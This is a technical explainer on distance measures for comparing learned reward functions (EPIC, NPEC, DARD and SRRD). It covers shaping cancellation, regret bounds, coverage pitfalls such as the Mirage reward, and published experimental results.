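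Shaping R with a potential Φ changes all four terms, but the changes cancel. In the table below, Φ̄ is the average potential over the state distribution. The last column shows the values for the move from A to B in the shaped copy, where γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. With uniform distributions, Φ̄ is 2.

| Term | What shaping adds to it | Move from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 2 |
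| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) | −1.5 |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ | −1 |
| −γm̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The term γm(s′) cancels the potential of the next state, and −m(s) cancels the potential of the current one. Only multiples of the average potential remain, and the last term removes them. That term shifts every reward by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation, so Gleave and colleagues leave it out when they estimate EPIC from samples.

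Suppose the agent acts at random and every step takes it to a random state. The value of s is then m(s) + γm̄/(1 − γ), and the canonical form is R shaped with this value as the potential. Shaping a reward with Φ lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s), so Φ cancels when the canonical form uses the lowered value as its potential. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical form as the shaped and shifted version of R whose average reward for leaving any state is zero.

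For the shaped copy in the two-cell world, the average reward for leaving A is 1.5, the average for leaving B is −2.5, and the overall average is −0.5.

| Transition | Shaped copy | γm(s′) | −m(s) | −γm̄ | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 3 | −1.25 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| B to B | −1 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

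For the true reward, every average is 0.5, so the canonical form is the reward minus 0.5, which gives 0.5 for arriving in B and −0.5 for arriving in A. The shaped copy has the same canonical form. The near miss becomes −0.05 for arriving in B and 0.05 for arriving in A. The reward 0, −1, 4, 3, whose correlation with the true reward was −0.24, becomes −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, the same canonical form as the true reward.

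The averages include combinations that never happen, such as choosing "stay" in A and landing in B. (The numbers above assume that the reward depends only on the two cells, not on the action.) Gleave and colleagues included these combinations deliberately, because doing so makes the canonical form independent of the transition function and the starting states, and because a move that is impossible in training may be possible where the reward is later used. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward must then assign values to transitions unlike any in its training data, and that these values may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where many transitions are missing from the data.

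A single wrong number in R can also affect the canonical form of other transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward of one transition (x, u, x′) by λ changes the shaping term by at most

λ × (1 + γP(x)) × P(u) × P(x′)

where P is the probability under the chosen distributions. In the two-cell world with uniform distributions, this is about 0.31λ. On a grid with 100 cells and five actions, it is about 0.002λ. This is a reason to spread the distributions widely, because concentrating them on a few states lets an error there distort everything else.

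### From canonical form to distance

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a coverage distribution of transitions. The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts in the comparison, and the state and action distributions determine what the evaluator subtracts from each reward. The table below gives the distances of four inferred rewards from the true reward under uniform coverage. The second row is the reward from earlier that has the right best policy but ranks other policies wrongly.

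| Inferred reward | Root-mean-square error | EPIC distance | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, −2, 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Staying reward | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Near miss | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

Pointwise error ranks these four rewards in exactly the wrong order. EPIC ranks the shaped copy first and the near miss last. It also distinguishes the shaped copy from the reward in the second row, which regret cannot do as long as the agent can carry out the best policy.

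An EPIC distance of 0.71 means no correlation, and a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5. Rewards with a correlation of 0.98 are still 0.1 apart.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so an evaluator who lacks the true reward can still use it to compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and giving more credence to the larger groups because more of the results agree. That seems reasonable only if the methods don't share the same mistakes. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* uses EPIC as a training objective, fitting a reward model to video demonstrations by minimising its EPIC distance from rewards based on annotated subtasks.

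### Two baselines

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they built two.

Episode return correlation is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to the same set of trajectories. It is a natural measure because the agent maximises return, and earlier researchers had already drawn scatter plots of one return against the other. Shaping does not affect the distance if all trajectories start in the same state and, when episodes terminate, also end in the same state. With random starts, the distance can be large even between rewards that differ only by shaping, because shaping subtracts an amount from the return that depends on the starting state.

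The two-cell world has random starts. For trajectories from an agent that acts at random, the episode return correlation distance between the true reward and the shaped copy is 0.60, although the two are equivalent. Shaping the near miss with the same potential leaves its reversed ranking of policies unchanged, yet its distance from the shaped copy is only 0.15. Both rewards give very different returns for starting in A and starting in B, and this shared difference outweighs their disagreement about where to go.

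The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches through every rescaled and shaped version of the inferred reward for the one closest to the true reward. Searching over versions of both rewards at once would be useless, because any reward can shrink towards zero and the smallest distance would always be zero. So the true reward stays fixed, and the evaluator divides the result by the distance from the true reward to the nearest pure shaping term:

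NPEC = (distance from the true reward to the nearest version of the inferred reward) / (distance from the true reward to the nearest pure shaping term)

The nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) distance, a baseline for EPIC, ignores shaping and scale by construction. In theory it lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't always symmetric. Gleave and colleagues show this with an undiscounted example in which the agent stays in whichever of two states it starts in. One reward function gives 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other gives 1 in both. Using average absolute error, the distance between them is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

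In practice, searching for the best potential is the bigger problem. In large tasks the evaluator has to train a neural network to represent the potential, and training may not find the best one. The numerator and denominator may then both be too high, so the ratio could be wrong in either direction. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the ratio often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

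### A loose bound on regret

The main theorem about EPIC limits the regret of an agent that follows the best policy for the inferred reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the agent's behaviour. It is large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under the best policy for either reward as under the coverage distribution.

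The 16 comes from a few generous steps:

- Rescale both canonical forms so that their root-mean-square size is 1. The EPIC distance is then half the root-mean-square difference between them, so their average absolute difference is at most twice the EPIC distance.
- Along a policy's path, this difference can be at most K times as large, and summing over discounted time gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Regret involves two such comparisons, which brings the constant to 4K/(1 − γ).
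- Undo the rescaling. The canonical form has four terms, none of them larger than R in root-mean-square size, so it is at most four times as large as R. That makes 16.

In the two-cell world with uniform coverage over all eight triples of state, action and next state, K is 8, ‖R‖₂ is 0.71 and 1/(1 − γ) is 2. The bound is therefore 181 times the distance. For the near miss, it limits the regret to 181, but no policy in this world can have a regret above 2. The bound rules out a regret of 2 only when the distance is below about 0.011.

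The bound is looser in larger environments. A three-by-three grid with five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 possible triples of state, action and next state. If the best policy settles in one cell and repeats a single transition, uniform coverage gives K = 405. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is either 1 or −1, the bound is 648,000 times the distance. The largest possible loss is 200, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0003.

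An evaluator can reduce K by leaving out impossible transitions. On a grid where moves always work, only 45 of the 405 triples can occur, so K falls to at most 45. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that the proof's step from EPIC distance to root-mean-square difference holds only if the coverage distribution draws states, actions and next states independently, from the same distributions as the canonical form. Coverage limited to possible transitions usually violates this condition, as does coverage taken from recordings of an agent. Gleave and colleagues used such recordings in most of their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the distances they report there.

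The bound therefore has little use as a number, but it does show that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. In a finite world, uniform coverage keeps K at or below the number of triples for any transition function, so this result holds even in untested environments. Retraining an agent in one maze can't give that assurance. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, assuming that neither reward function changes too abruptly.

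A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. In an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero, however different the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret when regret is measured relative to the range of achievable returns. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* also criticizes EPIC for "serious pathologies in some settings".

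### Tests on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues began their 2020 experiments with three-by-three grids, where they could calculate EPIC exactly. They used uniform distributions over states and actions, and a coverage distribution that weighted every state-action pair equally. Two of their rewards, "Sparse" and "Dense", look quite different on a map, but the EPIC distance between them is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse.

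The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. These two rewards have different best policies only if the agent can slip. EPIC detects the difference even on a grid where the agent never slips, because the coverage distribution gives stepping off the cliff the same weight as any other move. The distance doesn't determine how likely a slip must be before the agent should change its route. A detour that lowers the reward by 1 is worth taking if it avoids more than roughly a one-in-four chance of a fall that lowers it by 4.

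NPEC gave similar results on these grids but distinguished less clearly between rewards. Its distances from a reward called "Penalty" to the other rewards were all between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

The next task, PointMass, has continuous states, so all the methods estimate their distances from samples. An agent on a line accelerates left or right and tries to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. Each comes with and without a penalty for accelerating hard. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for the equivalent pairs. NPEC gave 0.58 for one such pair because its search hadn't found the right potential. Episode return correlation gave 0.56 for another because the agent's starting position was random.

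Gleave and colleagues also timed each method on 25 comparisons between five PointMass rewards. The last column shows the width of the widest 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per average | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per average | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| Episode return correlation | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
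| Training agents on each reward | 4 hours 6 minutes | not applicable |

The quick version of EPIC is good enough for most purposes, but it needs many reward values because it recalculates the averages for every sampled transition. Even the 17-second version needed about 17 million reward values, and the longer one about a billion. Getting that many is easy when the reward is a small network, but hard when each value takes a lot of resources to obtain.

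EPIC was arguably less informative than episode return correlation in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Some rewards there are for running and others for doing backflips, each either forwards or backwards. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they had nothing in common, while episode return correlation gave lower distances to pairs that favoured the same direction. Gleave and colleagues think episode return correlation may be attractive in such cases because it is easy to implement, but warn against relying on it alone.

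### Learned rewards in two mazes

The more important test is whether a small distance predicts good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, the pair of mazes described earlier. They computed each distance in the training maze under three kinds of coverage: recordings of an agent that acts at random, of an expert, and of an agent that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. The last two columns of the table give the average returns of the agents they trained on each reward.

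| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Inferred from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
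| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving out Mirage, the four learned rewards showed the same pattern in both mazes: small distances went with high returns and large distances with low ones. The adversarial rewards did badly even though Gleave and colleagues had trained five versions of each and kept the one with the highest true return. Distance and regret also rose and fell together while the rewards were being trained.

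EPIC distances changed little across the three kinds of coverage. Each learned reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the rewards never changed. Under random coverage, the state-only adversarial reward was about eight times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was, and under expert coverage it was about five times as far. The same ratio dropped from 96 to 2 for NPEC and from 22 to 1.5 for episode return correlation.

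This is encouraging, but it covers only four learned rewards in one task, and they fall into two groups so far apart that almost any sensible measure would separate them. Within the groups, distance predicts less. The preference reward is about twice as far from the truth as the reward fitted to labels, yet agents trained on it did better in the test maze. The two adversarial rewards have quite different distances but almost equally bad returns. The label and preference rewards also had some advantage, because Gleave and colleagues trained them on fresh samples from a coverage distribution, which contained the kind of transition used to evaluate them. How far such results carry over to other tasks was not settled in 2020, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still lists the link between better performance and better alignment as an open question in reward design.

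### Bad coverage and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also tested four unsuitable coverage distributions. The first shuffled the states, actions and next states from random recordings. The second drew positions and speeds from random noise, producing physically impossible jumps. The third confined the agent to a tiny "jail" away from the goal, and the fourth had the agent walk to the corner opposite the goal.

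| Coverage | Reward labels | Preferences | Adversarial, state only | Adversarial, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled recordings | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.573 | 0.771 |
| Random noise | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.541 | 0.628 |
| Jail | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.713 | 0.558 |
| Wrong corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.710 | 0.669 |

By their own numbers, EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes in two of the four cases, though they write that it changes in only one. In the jail, the reward fitted to labels falls from first place to third, and in the wrong corner, the two adversarial rewards swap places. NPEC's ranking also changes in two cases, so EPIC was no more robust than NPEC on this test.

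Coverage that is too broad can make rewards look more different than they are. In the noise row, a reward that trains near-expert agents gets a distance of 0.398, because most of the comparison concerns jumps that no agent can make. Gleave and colleagues warn in their slides that, as a rule of thumb, narrow coverage makes rewards look more similar than they are.

The Mirage reward was designed to exploit this weakness. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot, the mirage, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The mirage is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall. An agent that acts at random rarely gets there, and the expert has even less reason to go. Under random coverage, Mirage has a distance of 0.017, half that of the best learned reward. Under expert coverage, its distance is the same as the estimated distance between the true reward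 and itself. An evaluator who used either coverage distribution would pick Mirage over all four learned rewards, but the agents trained on it were among the worst in the experiment.

In the two-cell world, the mirage is the earlier reward that wrongly gives 5 for staying in A and leads to the largest possible regret, 2. Suppose actions are uniformly distributed and the evaluator draws both cells of each transition independently, choosing A with probability p. The canonical form uses the same p, so the condition that Skalse and colleagues identified holds.

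| Probability of A | EPIC distance | K | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 800 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

The distance shrinks as A becomes rarer, even though the reward and the damage stay the same. This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because K grows much faster than the distance falls. But someone who reports only the distance leaves out K, the term that reflects the danger.

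Gleave and colleagues respond that any method which treats the reward as a black box, including training an agent on it, can only judge the transitions that come up during testing. This is true, but the methods differ in how the transitions are selected. An agent trained on Mirage looks for high reward, so it tends to go where the reward is wrong. It did so in the maze, and its returns of about −30 revealed the error. A fixed set of recordings can reveal the error only if it happens to include those transitions.

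Their remedy is the mixture, which gives Mirage a distance of 0.397. The expert part takes the agent round the wall, and the random part makes it wander off the route, so the recordings include the mirage. They recommend this kind of broad coverage, which includes everything an agent could plausibly do but excludes impossible moves. It worked here partly because the mirage was close enough to the expert's route for a wandering agent to reach it. To be sure of covering the places where an agent would go under the inferred reward, an evaluator would have to train an agent on that reward and add its transitions, and EPIC was meant to avoid that training.

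## Distances for limited data: DARD and SRRD

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over moves from each state to every state, including moves that the agent can't make. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of current and next cells, but an agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right can produce fewer than 400 of them (360 if moves into walls don't count). When EPIC averages the reward for moves from a cell, at least 96 of the 100 next cells are ones the agent can't reach in one step.

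This does little harm if the reward is a handwritten formula, because the formula usually gives a sensible value for a jump across the grid. A learned reward also returns a value, but nothing in its training data constrains that value. Blake Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. If the evaluator has only a table of recorded rewards, the table has no entry for such a jump.

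Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos call this shortage transition sparsity in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. It can come from recording too few trajectories or from limits on how the agent can move. More data would fix only the first cause. Transition sparsity is different from reward sparsity, where the agent rarely receives a reward.

### DARD: averaging over nearby moves

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's two stages but replaces the random next states with ones that a transition model predicts. The canonical form is

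C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, X)] + γE[R(s′, A, Y)] − γE[R(X, A, Y)]

Here A is a random action, X is a state the agent might reach from s, and Y is a state it might reach from s′. The distance is again the Pearson distance between two canonical forms, computed over a coverage distribution.

Shaping cancels for the same reason as in EPIC. The term that starts in s′ removes the potential of s′ and leaves γ²Φ(Y). The term that starts in s removes the potential of s and leaves −γΦ(X). The last term cancels both remaining terms. In the two-cell world, the agent can reach both cells from either one, so DARD and EPIC give the same canonical form with uniform actions.

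The terms that start in s and s′ use only moves that the transition model allows. The last term can also include moves the model rules out, because it pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s′. Suppose the agent steps one cell to the right in the middle of a grid. X can be any of the four cells around s, and Y any of the four around s′. Nine of the 16 possible pairs are single steps, and the other seven are jumps of three cells. Wulfe and colleagues accept these jumps because they are much closer to the training data than the transitions EPIC uses.

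Unlike EPIC, however, DARD depends on the environment. Suppose two rewards differ only for stepping through a door that stays locked during training. DARD gives them a distance of 0, since no predicted move goes through the door. If somebody later unlocks it, agents that optimise the two rewards may behave very differently. EPIC would have detected the difference if both rewards had meaningful values for that step. DARD is therefore suitable when the evaluator is confident that the environment will work the same way in use. Wulfe and colleagues argue that many physical settings meet this condition.

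### Moving balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compares the true reward with five others. The first is a shaped version of the true reward. The second, called "feasibility", matches the shaped reward on possible transitions but returns random noise on impossible ones. The third is a network trained on labels from the shaped reward. The fourth is a network trained on the same kind of labels but with actions and next states shuffled, which exposes it to the impossible transitions that EPIC uses. The fifth is inferred from preferences.

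The distances below are computed from recordings of an agent that acts at random. The returns are the average true returns of agents trained on each reward, and every value is an average over five complete runs.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
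| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Labels, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Labels, ordinary data | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two networks trained on labels give the clearest evidence of what goes wrong with EPIC. In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on either network earned about the same return, but the networks' EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.014 and 0.690, and the second is close to the value for no correlation. The difference came from transitions the networks had not been trained on. Bouncing Balls was a severe test because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that they knew would give wild values on impossible moves. In Reacher, where the networks received the raw states and actions, the gap was smaller but still large (0.027 against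 0.182).

EPIC also misranked two rewards in Reacher. It put the preference reward slightly closer to the true one than the reward trained on ordinary labels, although agents trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, both in this comparison and in one using recordings of an expert, where the distances were 0.251 for the preference reward and 0.184 for the other.

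DARD tracked the order of the returns better than their size. In Reacher, the distance rose only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return fell from 82.3 to 32.8. In Bouncing Balls, a reward with a larger distance, 0.110, produced good agents. An evaluator therefore can't apply a DARD threshold from one task to another. The returns are also an imperfect standard, because in Bouncing Balls the agents trained on the true reward did worst in the table, probably because the shaped rewards gave the learner more guidance.

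The table covers few rewards, most of them good, so Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 rewards for the arm with random weights on three components: distance from the target, effort, and a bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this pattern depended on the sign of the bonus weight, since a negative weight teaches the arm to avoid the target. Some rewards with small distances still led to low returns because they gave so little guidance that training hadn't finished.

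### When the transition model is wrong

DARD needs a transition model, which the evaluator may have to learn from data. Errors in the model can't make DARD report a difference between two rewards that differ only by shaping, because the shaping cancels whatever the model predicts. For other pairs, DARD may report a difference that will never affect behaviour if the model predicts impossible moves, or miss a real difference if the model never predicts certain moves. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model trained on data with almost no collisions. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then get a distance of 0, unless the recordings used for the comparison include collisions.

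Learned models worked well in the experiments except in Reacher with recordings of an expert, where replacing the simulator with a learned model lowered the preference reward's distance from 0.251 to 0.210. The learned model overestimated how far the arm ends up from the target, so it predicted fewer positions where a small movement decides whether the arm gets its bonus. The rewards differed most at those positions.

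### When neighbouring rewards are nearly equal

DARD did poorly in PointMaze, a maze task where EPIC's distances had predicted well which agents would be good or bad. Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward function on labels there and measured its distance from the true reward under random coverage. The distance was 0.015 with EPIC and 0.195 with DARD.

The reason is easier to see when the reward depends only on the current state. EPIC's canonical form is then γ times the difference between the reward in s′ and the average reward over all states. DARD's uses the average reward one step from s instead. Suppose the true reward rises by 0.01 per cell along a corridor of 100 cells, and a learned reward has independent random errors with a typical size of 0.01. EPIC compares each cell with the whole corridor, where most true differences are much larger than the errors, so the distance is only about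 0.02. DARD compares each cell with its immediate surroundings, where the true differences are no larger than the errors, so the distance is about 0.30.

Wulfe and colleagues confirmed this explanation by making each time step in the maze five times longer, so that a single move changed the reward more. DARD's distance dropped from 0.195 to 0.016. They advise against using DARD where nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as with a robot that acts many times per second and has a smooth reward. However, the original distance of 0.195 may not have been wrong, because agents trained on the learned reward in the original maze averaged a return of −8.02, compared with −4.73 for agents trained on the true one.

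The maze also protected EPIC because the maze's true reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Learned rewards tend not to depend on the next state either, so they give an impossible jump almost the same value as an ordinary step. Gleave and colleagues' good results in this maze are therefore weak evidence that EPIC works well for rewards that do depend on the next state.

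### What missing transitions do to the estimate

DARD assumes the evaluator can get the reward of any transition the model generates, but often the evaluator has only a fixed table of transitions and their rewards. Yu and colleagues consider reward distances particularly suitable for data sets that include true rewards, but such data sets rarely contain every transition the formulas use.

When rewards are stored in a table, the usual estimate of EPIC adds up the recorded rewards for leaving a state and divides by the number of transitions the state would have with full coverage, so a missing transition counts as a reward of zero. If the table has only a quarter of the transitions out of s, the average cancels only a quarter of Φ(s), and the other three quarters stay in the canonical form.

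Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated environment with eight states and one action. Every reward was 1 plus a shaping term with γ = 0.5 and random potentials between −20 and 20. Without the shaping, all transitions have the same reward, so the canonical value of any transition should be 0. They estimated this value for one transition across 1,000 simulations.

| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's estimate |
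|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 33% | 2.84 |
| 77% | 7.36 |

The estimate averages about 0 in all three cases, but an evaluator has only one table and so gets only one estimate. If the potentials are spread evenly over their range, the raw reward has a standard deviation of about 12.9. In that case, with 77% of the transitions missing, EPIC removes less than half of the spread that shaping causes. DARD and SRRD, the latter proposed by Nyanhongo and colleagues, both had lower standard deviations than EPIC when transitions were missing.

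### How SRRD cancels the leftover shaping

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts from a mixture of the two earlier formulas. Like DARD, it averages over the states that actually follow s and s′. Like EPIC, it uses the whole sample for the remaining average, because DARD's nearby states may miss the wider context. The mixture is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

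S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains the states that follow s, except terminal ones. S₃ contains every state in which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ contains every state in which one ends.

This formula removes the potentials of s and s′ but leaves four average potentials behind:

γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

The reward for leaving a group of states contains minus the potential of that group. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore cancel each leftover potential by adding a reward for leaving its group, with the same coefficient as the leftover. Each added reward also contains the potential of the states where the agent lands. To make these new terms cancel in pairs, they use S₅ as the landing states for both S₁ and S₄, and S₆ for both S₂ and S₃. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ the states that follow S₂.

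| Term in SRRD's canonical form | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S₂) |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) |
| Total | 0 |

The first six terms use transitions in the direction the agent moves, so the recorded data is likely to contain those transitions. The last two terms don't follow that direction, because they pair states from the whole sample with landing states near s or s′. At least some of those pairs should be in the data, since S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃.

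The overlap can be very small. In the middle of a ten-by-ten grid, S₅ has nine cells. Pairing them with all 100 cells gives 900 transitions, of which only 36 are single steps. The other 96% are impossible, so SRRD's last two terms have the same problem as EPIC's averages. These two terms do less damage because they have higher powers of γ and involve averages over several potentials rather than the potential of one state.

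### What the robustness theorem assumes

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound on the leftover shaping for each method, as a fraction of the largest value the canonical form could take. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD.

The theorem assumes that the two tables being compared hold equivalent rewards and exactly the same transitions, and that they include almost all the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics. The last assumption is doubtful when there are very few recordings.

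The theorem's ranking is also less informative than it looks. The proof allows up to 2M of leftover shaping for all three methods. The bounds differ only because the proof divides by the number of reward terms remaining in each formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A longer formula therefore gets a better bound even if it leaves just as much shaping behind. The paper warns that the order may not hold in practice.

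The steps of the proof contain a better argument. Before the proof rounds γ up to 1, the worst-case leftovers are (1 + γ)M for EPIC, (γ + γ²)M for DARD and (γ² + γ³)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the main sparsity experiments, these are 1.7M, 1.19M and 0.83M. By this argument, SRRD's advantage shrinks as γ approaches 1.

SRRD also has a regret bound of the same form as EPIC's, but with a factor of 32 instead of 16, because SRRD's canonical form has eight terms and EPIC's has four. The bound requires starting states and next states to have the same distribution.

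### Recognising two versions of the same reward

To test SRRD on sparse data, Nyanhongo and colleagues generated a reward and a shaped copy of it on a 20-by-20 grid, with shaping terms one to five times as large as the reward. They sampled each using 1 to 2,000 trajectories of an agent that acts at random, then calculated the distance, which should be 0. They repeated this 200 times for each number of trajectories and did the same for a discrete version of Bouncing Balls.

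When the agent jumped to a random state on 10% of its moves, coverage rose with the number of trajectories. SRRD's distance approached 0 fastest, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only make single steps, coverage stayed low however many trajectories were sampled, because at most 1,600 of the grid's 640,000 conceivable transitions were possible. SRRD was clearly the best here, and EPIC was almost as bad as a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation.

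EPIC does poorly partly because it counts missing transitions as zeros. Nyanhongo and colleagues also tried dividing by the number of transitions found, which generally improved the results when data were sparse. SRRD still did best, especially at coverage of 20% or less.

Another remedy is to predict the missing rewards by regression. This helped all three methods when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's coordinates. When the rewards were random or sinusoidal, the predictions were poor and the evaluator did better without them.

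These tests involve only equivalent rewards, so a measure that always returned 0 would get a perfect score. SRRD also needs the difference between the rewards to be close to pure shaping. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest shaped reward, SRRD did no better than EPIC, DARD or the plain Pearson distance.

SRRD can fail even without such noise. On a 15-by-15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred a reward from an agent that tends to move diagonally, then compared two shaped samples of that reward. The samples come from equivalent rewards, so the ideal distance is 0. With every possible move in the data, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33. They treat 0.58, rather than 0, as the benchmark for smaller samples, which gave 0.56 to 0.64 depending on how the sampling agent moved. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to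 0.70. A likely cause is that even a complete record of possible moves lacks nearly all the transitions in SRRD's last two terms.

### Identifying agents by their rewards

A useful distance must also separate rewards that differ. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by using distances to identify which agent a reward came from. They collected many sets of trajectories from each of several agents with different habits, and assigned a reward to every set. Some rewards were hand-written or came from game scores, and three inverse reinforcement learning methods produced the rest. They used 70% of the rewards for training and 30% for testing. A classifier labelled each test reward by a vote among the closest training rewards.

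The experiments used seven domains, including a simulated drone battle, two video games, robot manipulation and hospital records. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the four kinds of reward.

| Domain | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone Combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
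| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic (robot manipulation) | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD has the highest average in every domain, but its lead is modest. Over all 28 combinations of domain and reward type, it labelled 73.6% correctly, compared with 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% for the plain Pearson distance. DARD was worse than EPIC in four of the seven domains, so its advantage in the experiments of Wulfe and colleagues doesn't carry over to this use. The hospital task was to identify a patient's type of illness, and its scores are best compared with 46%, the accuracy of always guessing the one category that 187 of the 409 patients belonged to.

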